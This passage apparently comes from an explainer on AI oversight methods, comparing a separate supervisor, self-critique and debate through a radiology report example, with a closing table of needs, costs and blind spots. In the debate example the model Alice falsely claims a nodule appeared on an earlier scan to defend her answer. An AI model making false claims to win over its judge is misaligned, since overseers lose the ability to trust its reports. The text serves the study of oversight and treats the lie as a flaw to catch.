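With self-critique, the same model rereads the report in a new conversation to look for faults, so it may now notice the last line. But if it left out the nodule because it wrongly treats small nodules as unimportant, it will probably approve its own answer.

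In a debate, Alice defends the pneumonia diagnosis on its own. Bob argues for adding a follow-up scan and quotes the last line of the report. Alice replies that the nodule already appeared on a scan three years ago. The judge opens the earlier report, finds no nodule and sides with Bob. The judge had to check only that claim rather than the whole record. Without an earlier report, it would have had to decide which model to believe.

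Alice also learns less from this one case than the supervised worker does, because she gets a low reward but no corrected answer. The developer could show her Bob's argument and ask for a revision, but Bob would then be acting as a supervisor.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supervisor | A model that notices faults the worker overlooks, and some way to test its critiques | A second model to run and keep up to date, plus a revision for each critique | Mistakes that both models share, and false criticism that nothing tests |
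| Self-critique | A model that can judge its own work, preferably in a new conversation or with an outside check | Extra calls to the same model, and training in both roles if it criticises poorly | Mistakes that come from the model's own misunderstanding |
| Debate | A critic that is better than the judge at finding errors, a judge that checks claims, and limits on the critic | Slower training in two roles, plus many calls to the judge, but nothing extra afterwards if only the answer is used | Flaws that neither debater can find, and false arguments that the judge believes |
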